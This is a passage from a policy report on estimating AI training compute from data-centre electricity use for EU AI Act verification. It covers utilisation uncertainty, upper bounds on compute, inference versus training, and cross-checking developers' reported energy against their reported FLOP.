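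Utilisation is the hardest number to pin down. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and they can draw a lot of power while they wait, so a meter does not show how much calculation they did. Suppose utilisation could be anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent. For the GB200 site, the result is then

1.5 × 10²⁷ × 0.25 to 0.6 = 3.7 × 10²⁶ to 9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If an inspector did not know which of the two chips the site used, the bottom of the range would fall to 2.3 × 10²⁶, and the top would be about four times the bottom. If the 100 MW also came from a satellite estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the top would be almost eight times the bottom. A meter reading and the name of the chip would remove most of the avoidable error, and both are easy to report.

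### What electricity data shows about AI training

Utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent, so electricity use sets an upper limit on compute. With GB200 chips and a PUE of 1.2, one megawatt-hour can supply at most 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. An AI developer that used 10,000 MWh at such a site could not have used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model there.

The limit is much less useful for finding out whether a developer has crossed the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because large sites can cross it quickly. At full speed, the 100 MW site would need 1,450 MWh, which it uses in under 15 hours. At 25 per cent utilisation, it would take about two and a half days. Even that longer run would be less than 1 per cent of the site's annual total, too little for anyone to spot.

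Growth is easier to see. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 went from 239 MW of IT power in October 2025 to 946 MW in June 2026. Quarterly meter readings, like those the CSO now publishes for Ireland as a whole, would show such an expansion within months. But they would not show the extra compute a developer gained by replacing old chips with new ones while using the same amount of electricity.

Electricity data cannot show whose model the machines were running. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, in which the company says it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while selling computing capacity there to Anthropic. Cursor, which makes coding software, also uses the site. One meter reading would cover all three companies' work. An inspector could use SpaceX's invoices to divide the reading among them, then compare the result with the figures its customers report.

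Total electricity use also doesn't show how much went to training and how much to inference. The pattern of demand over the day can hint at the split. ESB Networks records its largest customers' use every 15 minutes, and demand that rose each morning and fell each night would suggest that the servers were answering users. But the rapid swings that training causes would disappear in a 15-minute average, and batteries can smooth them too. Steady demand could come from training or from inference that customers had scheduled to run overnight.

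An inspector can check reported compute against reported energy if both cover the same work and the developer names the chip. Suppose a developer reports 10²⁷ FLOP on GB200 chips, using 100,000 MWh at a PUE of 1.2. That much electricity allows at most 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so at least one figure must be wrong. If it reported 10²⁵ FLOP for the same electricity, its chips would have reached only 1.4 per cent of their peak speed. It may have counted failed runs in the energy figure but not in the compute figure, or understated its compute to stay near the AI Act's threshold. Either way, the inspector would have good reason to ask for the server logs.

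In 2024, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP of compute and 570 to 760 MWh of electricity. If it used H100s at a PUE of 1.2, these figures imply that the chips averaged 19 to 25 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, which is plausible.

Checking reported energy against reported compute works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. The AI Act lets a provider estimate energy from compute, and an estimate made that way will agree with the compute figure even if the compute figure is wrong.
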